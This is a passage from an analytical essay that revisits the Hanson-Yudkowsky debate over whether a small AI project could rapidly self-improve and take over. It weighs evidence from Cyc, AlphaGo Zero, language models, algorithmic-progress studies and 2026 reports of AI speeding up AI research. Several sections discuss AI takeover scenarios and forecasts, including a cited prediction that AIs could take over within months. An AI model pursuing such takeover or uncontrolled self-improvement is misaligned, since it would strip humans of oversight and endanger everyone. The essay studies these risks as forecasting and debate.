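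The paper also addresses Hanson's threshold, the idea that learning to accumulate knowledge may have been a gain that a species can make only once. Yudkowsky answers that humans may be barely over the threshold, since we pass on skills slowly through speech, whereas AIs could copy them outright. He then gives a counterargument that deserves more attention than his answer. If a thousand beings each pass on 1% of what they learn, simply multiplying the two numbers gives them a shared stock worth ten lifetimes of learning, which beats any number of beings who each have only their own. By the same calculation, a thousand beings who share perfectly would have a stock worth 1,000 lifetimes, while a hundred million who share 1% would have one worth a million. Crossing the threshold was therefore decisive, but perfect sharing would not let a small group beat a large civilisation. An AI could overcome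 this disadvantage only by making enough copies of itself, which depends on how much computing power it has.

### A small genome and ten missing insights

Yudkowsky also argued more directly, from the size of the human genome, that the brain's design is simple. The genome holds about 750 megabytes of data, and he thought at least 90% of it was junk. That leaves at most 75 megabytes to specify the whole body, including the brain. He called the brain "simply not a very complicated artifact" compared with the Windows Vista operating system, and doubted that understanding it could require a thousand deep mathematical insights.

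He reached his own guess of about ten differently, by taking Judea Pearl's work on causality as an example of one insight, looking through an encyclopedia of cognitive science, and judging how many more insights of that size were missing. He admitted that this was an intuition.

The genome limits how much design a newborn brain can contain, but only loosely. At fifty characters a line, 75 megabytes would hold 1.5 million lines of computer code, enough for many thousands of small tricks. A short design can also take a very long time to find. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first animals to humans.

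The argument also partly supports Hanson. If the genome is too small to hold what an adult knows, most of the detail in an adult mind must come from learning, which is close to his claim that minds are mostly content. But it also means a fairly compact design can acquire that content in a couple of decades, given a society to learn from. It remains open whether a machine could do so much faster than everyone else, and the size of the genome has no bearing on that question.

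### Byrnes's revival of the small project

In June 2025 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes revived the brain-in-a-basement scenario on similar grounds in *Foom & Doom 1*. He argues that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is more or less one learning method repeated across a hundred million similar units. The genome is small and little evolution separates us from chimpanzees, yet this one design enabled humans to invent farming, computers and rockets. He infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that current AI systems lack and that somebody will eventually find.

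Byrnes goes further than Yudkowsky in some respects. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train and run a system with human ability. Once the new approach does anything impressive, he expects superintelligence to take no more than about 30 person-years of further research and to arrive within two years, perhaps almost immediately. He doesn't think this requires an AI to improve itself. A method that learns as people do would first have to reach human understanding through learning, and he thinks more training would take it further.

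Some readers doubted that the cortex holds such a secret. One noted that several different designs for artificial networks perform about as well as the standard one, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Another answered that the designs might share a limitation. A third objected that a graphics card has too little memory. If each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections needs one byte, the total is 100 terabytes, or about 3,000 times the memory of a 32-gigabyte card. This estimate depends on a brain connection being equivalent to one stored number in an artificial network, which nobody has established. Others asked why anyone should expect the discovery soon, when neuroscientists have been looking for it for decades.

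Byrnes had anticipated the last objection. He pointed out that a million-dollar prize had not produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture linked to the distribution of prime numbers, and that the proof might still be elegant. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages. Someone may yet find a short proof, but for now the example looks more like Hanson's picture of a hard problem, which takes an enormous number of small steps to solve.

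Even if Byrnes is right about the simple core, his scenario does not clearly favour a single project. He expects that tens of thousands of groups could train such a system once the method is known. The first project would have to keep the method secret or finish before the others could copy it. His case for a local takeover therefore depends on a short interval between an impressive system and a superintelligent one, which is the least certain part of his argument.

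### How much speed adds

Yudkowsky described a mind running a million times faster than a brain. He correctly said that it would experience a subjective year in thirty-one seconds, but he was wrong that all the time since Socrates would pass in about eight hours. Socrates died in 399 BC, about 2,400 years before the debate, and at that rate 2,400 years would take about 21 hours.

A more serious problem is the source of the million figure. Yudkowsky compared a chip running at two billion cycles per second with neurons firing two hundred times per second, which is actually a ratio of ten million. Neither rate measures how fast a mind thinks, because a chip's cycle is one very small operation, while billions of neurons work at once. Computers have a clear advantage only in work whose steps must happen in sequence, since a neuron that fires a hundred times a second allows at most a hundred such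 steps per second.

By 2013 Yudkowsky himself gave thinking speed a smaller role. He expected better methods to matter more, and wrote that people who merely thought faster would not be superintelligent. Faster thinking also doesn't speed up the outside world, and he suggested that astronomers who thought twice as fast would mostly be twice as frustrated about getting telescope time.

### Whole-brain emulation

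Hanson made an exception for whole-brain emulation because a brain scan would capture what the brain's owner knows along with the machinery that uses it, so the makers of an emulation would not have to collect the content piece by piece. He compared emulation to decoding a signal from aliens, which is noise until someone finds the code and can then learn the aliens' technical secrets at a high rate. Yudkowsky made a similar comparison about the step from chimpanzee to human, saying that dialling 90% of his phone number correctly does not get you 90% of him.

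In the transcript that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Hanson said the danger depends on which part of brain emulation technology comes last. If scanning is the final obstacle, everyone can see the cost falling, and he expected a large consortium to pay for the last scan. If it is modelling how brain cells behave, success is harder to predict, and one team could get there unexpectedly. Yudkowsky said the first emulation might run at a thousandth of human speed or a thousand times faster, depending on the price of hardware at the time. Hanson added that if every team could run emulations twenty times faster than a brain, the whole economy would speed up without giving any one team a lead.

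This exception fits the rest of Hanson's view, because an emulation gets its power from copied content and needs no new theory of thinking. But it also shows that progress can be sudden even when it requires vast content, if that content already exists in one place and a single missing step prevents a machine from using it. Yudkowsky thought the internet might be such a place for an AI that could read and understand it.

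## Evidence from AI systems, before and after 2011

In 2011 no machine could understand much of what it found on the internet, so Hanson and Yudkowsky had to argue from older programs. Douglas Lenat had built two of the most important ones.

### Eurisko and Cyc

Lenat wrote Eurisko around 1980. It searched for good designs by applying rules of thumb, and it stored each rule in a form that other rules could read and edit. Some rules proposed new rules and could even rewrite themselves. In a 2008 post, Yudkowsky describes how Eurisko turned a rule to investigate extreme cases into a rule to investigate cases close to the extremes. Eurisko designed the fleet that Lenat used to win a national tournament of the war game Traveller in 1981, and it also worked on computer circuits.

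Eurisko then stalled because its changes to its own rules led to too few further improvements, even though Lenat weeded out bad rules. This did not surprise Yudkowsky, because Eurisko changed its rules either blindly or by following other simple rules. Lenat concluded that the program knew too little. In his view, the more you know, the faster you can learn, so a program that starts with almost no knowledge will learn slowly however cleverly it edits itself.

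Douglas Lenat began Cyc in 1984 as a store of everyday knowledge that people enter by hand. To record that Bob is an engineer, they link a symbol for Bob to a symbol for engineers, and a reasoning program draws conclusions from chains of such links. Cyc's makers now claim 25 million entries. Hanson admired the project in 2008 and expected serious AI efforts to import its knowledge. Yudkowsky thought the symbols meant nothing to the machine. He proposed replacing every English word in an AI with a random string and seeing what it could still do. A chess program would play as well as before, but he thought Cyc could still do only a little logic and arithmetic.

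At Jane Street, Yudkowsky said that the case for Cyc had become "more and more falsified" over the years. Hanson conceded in his Overcoming Bias post that Cyc still didn't learn fast. He suggested that it might need more content, or that Lenat had sought the wrong content or format. The first explanation could excuse any failure of this kind. Blaming the format concedes more to Yudkowsky than it seems to, because how a mind stores knowledge about every topic is part of its architecture.

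### Watson, Norvig and cheaper hardware

Hanson's other examples were more recent. IBM's Watson had beaten two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011 by running more than a hundred techniques on each question and weighing the results. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, had argued that simple statistical methods with huge amounts of data work better than elegant theories of language.

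Hanson used both Watson and Norvig's approach as evidence against the architecture view, but they support different conclusions about how much of a system must be built by hand. Watson needed many hand-built parts, while Norvig's approach needed few. Norvig's approach also counted against Cyc, because using raw text doesn't require anyone to enter facts. Of the three, it looks most like what came later.

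Hanson also reported that older AI researchers see most new architectures as rearrangements of old ones. They may well be right, but a rearrangement can still be a large improvement. The Transformer, the network design behind most of today's language models, combined parts that mostly existed before Google researchers published it in 2017.

Later evidence better supported Hanson's claim that AI succeeds when cheaper hardware lets people run old methods with more computation. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network of a kind that dates from the 1980s, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin after about a week of training on two graphics cards. Over the next eight years, the computation used in leading training runs doubled roughly every six months.

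Even so, better methods deserved more than the "small credit" Hanson gave them. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that by 2019 it took 44 times less computation to match AlexNet. Chips that double in performance every two years would have improved about 11-fold in that time. They also cite Katja Grace's 2013 review for Yudkowsky's institute, which covered chess, Go and several kinds of mathematical problem. Grace found that gains from better algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, but mostly came in small steps.

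### The habits of AGI researchers

Yudkowsky also cited researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle any topic, who in 2011 concentrated on architecture and shared little content. Hanson answered that they were a small community, and that the vast majority of AI researchers collected and applied small insights. He added that academia discourages the large teams needed to combine a lot of content, because small changes to a big project are hard to publish.

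Hanson made the stronger argument in this exchange. Researchers choose what to study according to their beliefs and incentives, and the incentives changed once companies began paying for large teams. Google's 2023 report on its language model PaLM 2 lists more people for work on data (18) than for work on architecture.

### AlphaGo Zero

The best evidence for Yudkowsky's side came in October 2017, when the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. An earlier version, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had learned partly from human games. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and learned by playing itself. After three days, it beat the earlier version 100 games to 0.

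Yudkowsky wrote that AlphaGo Zero had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better as a result. He understood Hanson to be arguing that the need for such knowledge would prevent rapid gains across many subjects. He expected Hanson's side to reply that Go is a closed system where a program can practise against itself. In that case, he said, they should openly state their new assumption that even very fast minds can learn some things about the real world only slowly.

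Hanson replied that computer science has long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists, and that another such tool was weak evidence about minds with broad abilities. His view had always been consistent with a narrow tool improving quickly without much content.

The reply is fair, but it slightly understates how widely AlphaGo Zero's method applies. Within two months, DeepMind used nearly the same method for chess and the Japanese game shogi. But all three games have exact rules, so a program can generate as much accurate experience as its computers can handle. In 2019, DeepMind went back to starting from human games for StarCraft II, a more complicated video game. AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can do without human content where it can generate its own, but machines can't yet do that for most of what people know.

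### Language models

Large language models cover far more subjects. Their general design is fairly simple. A network of many similar layers learns to predict the next fragment of text. Developers train it with enormous computing power on a large share of what people have written. The design is architecture, and the facts and skills the network learns are content.

Hanson can cite these systems as support for his view because he expected future minds to draw their abilities mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources". But he was wrong about how AI would get there. In the comments on Jotto999's *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), Zack Davis recalls Hanson's prediction that AIs able to use Cyc would be feasible well before AIs able to use ordinary human writing. Hanson had also called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right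 mathematical design could produce human-level intelligence.

Yudkowsky can claim large language models as evidence for his side because they learned French, law and programming through one learning method, without anyone building a separate module for each. In 2021 he said he had made this kind of argument to Hanson, pointing out that people have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex". A reader later searched the published debate and could not find that remark, though Yudkowsky did argue there that human-level work in a field like biology would require a mind able to learn many other jobs.

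Yudkowsky was badly wrong about compute. In 2008 he guessed that a mind about as smart as a person could run on a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps one from 1996. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, which would have taken a 2008 desktop doing 100 billion operations a second roughly 100,000 years. Running a trained model takes far less compute, but a mind without enough compute to learn would be of little use for the rapid self-improvement known as "foom". Yudkowsky has since attributed the reliance on compute to the limits of today's researchers rather than to any basic fact about computer science. Nobody can test that explanation until someone finds a method that needs much less compute.

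At the Jane Street debate, Yudkowsky challenged Hanson to show that there is no master trick for acquiring content. Predicting the next piece of text comes fairly close to being one, but it relies on content that people have already written down and needs more computing power than a small project in a basement could have.

### The 2023 scoring

In 2023 a LessWrong contributor scored the debate's predictions by judging whether later evidence would have surprised Hanson's followers or Yudkowsky's more. Hanson scored slightly better.

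| Question | Yudkowsky's expectation | Hanson's expectation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc promising? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first? | AI | Brain emulation, marginally | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| Can AIs share content and improvements? | With difficulty, because designs differ | Fairly easily, once designs converge | Hanson |
| How much does compute matter? | Less than algorithms | A great deal | Hanson |
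| Does AI need human content? | A good architecture could skip much of it | Yes, vast amounts | Unclear |
| How many insights does AI need? | A few large ones | Many small ones | Unclear |

The verdict on sharing surprised readers most. Several objected that developers mostly train each new model from scratch and discard the old one, as Yudkowsky would have expected. Engineers can sometimes merge two networks by averaging their weights, but usually only if the networks shared their early training. The objection holds for learned content but is weaker for designs, because an improvement to the Transformer can help with speech, images and text, and shared designs are enough to keep rivals from pulling far ahead of one another.

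Another reader thought that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from a paper on the Transformer than from modern chips. The number of insights involved was just as hard to settle. OpenAI's Sam Altman had attributed GPT-4's improvement to a hundred little things, while a critic bet that someone would match GPT-4 with very simple code within a few years.

In 2022, in the thread under Jotto999's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote that he thought Yudkowsky looked unusually good on general as opposed to specialised engineering, and that Hanson's forecasts of when AI would arrive were particularly bad. But he pointed out that the debate was about whether a small group could quickly take over the world. AI projects had grown into billion-dollar efforts, and it looked even less likely than before that nine people could do this.

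Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released GPT-2, and that small software teams often beat large ones. Ten months later, Davis counted 290 people listed as contributors to GPT-4, and Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view. Davis also warned that judging whose worldview made events less surprising is too subjective to count as a forecasting record. That warning also applies to the table above.

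### A few changes or many

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that better methods made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern features from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same performance. Most features had improved efficiency less than twofold. Combined, the features and the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, improved efficiency 7.9 times, well short of the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

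The team then trained both designs at several sizes. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9 times to 29 times within the range they tested, and they extrapolated it to 352 times at 2023 levels of compute. A better rule for dividing compute between a bigger network and more text added a factor of 3.7, and everything else added a factor of about 2.6. The total gain is the product of these factors, roughly 3,360, so the team used logarithms to compare their shares. The Transformer accounts for 72% of the total on that measure, and the Transformer and the new rule together account for 88%.

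The Transformer looks like a chunky insight, which is a real problem for Hanson's claim that new architecture brings only minor gains. But its gains were large only for people with a lot of compute. At small scales, methods may have improved only about 20-fold in total, less than hardware did over a similar period. A project in a basement would have gained little from the Transformer and might not have noticed how good it was. Google also published the design, and its rivals built on it.

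The figure of 352 is uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the experimental results had to be extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute. The reconstruction also leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, which could include the effects of many small innovations.

Much of the missing gain may have come from data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined seven published model recipes with seven collections of text, from 2019 to 2025, and tested the resulting small models on ten sets of fairly easy questions. Better text made training 12 times more efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. These gains overlap, since multiplying them gives 44, but the reported joint improvement of 1.57 times a year compounds to only about 15 times over six years.

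That is good evidence for Hanson's emphasis on content, but the oldest recipe in the study was GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so the study leaves out the largest change that Gundlach and colleagues found. Patel and Han add that model research probably helped most by keeping very large training runs stable, which small experiments cannot show. They also suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large models.

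Together, the studies suggest that large changes in design are rare and are followed by years of better data and small refinements. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) describes a similar pattern in AI research since AlexNet, in which each breakthrough made new ideas possible and researchers used them up faster than after the previous one. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever, a co-author of AlexNet, thinks another change is due and expects an age of research from 2026, after five years in which progress came from scaling.

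### AI that speeds up AI research

By 2026 AI was speeding up the work of improving AI, which is the feedback that foom depends on. Researchers from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic. They estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative.

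In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take the findings to mean that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% in even their most aggressive model. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

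This is much closer to Yudkowsky's feedback loop than to the steady growth Hanson expected, but it is happening in a large company whose rivals also use AI for research. Hardware may also limit the loop. A common model treats an AI's capability as *A* × *T*, where *A* is the quality of its algorithms and *T* is its training compute, so better algorithms always help. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only while *T* is larger than *A*. Automated researchers could then invent much better algorithms but gain little from them until somebody built more data centres.

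A shortage of content might also slow the loop, for example if AIs need millions of worked examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that such shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it.

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), a small experiment in automated research, an AI agent redesigned an image-recognition network and raised its score by 27 percentage points. The first change it kept produced about four-fifths of the gain, and later refinements produced the rest. That first change added a kind of layer that Transformers already had, so the agent had mostly repaired a weak starting design rather than found a major new insight.

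Christiano now expects very rapid AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports Christiano's prediction that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. This is compatible with Christiano's earlier doubts that nine people in a basement could produce such progress, because progress can be fast without coming from a small team.

Hanson has forecast far slower progress. In a 2023 recap quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expected the world economy to enter a new growth transition sometime in the next few centuries. The transition would last about a decade, and the economy might then double every few months or faster. He had based his long timeline for AI partly on researchers' estimates of how far their fields had come towards human ability in 20 years. Melanie Mitchell estimated 5% for reasoning by analogy, and at that rate reaching human ability would take 400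 years. In 2022 Christiano gave an OpenAI model ten letter puzzles of the kind Mitchell had studied, and it got nine right.

Yudkowsky now worries less about a lone team. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares argue that if any company or group built superintelligence with anything like current techniques, it would kill everyone, whether or not that group had an insight its rivals lacked. They call for an international halt to its development.
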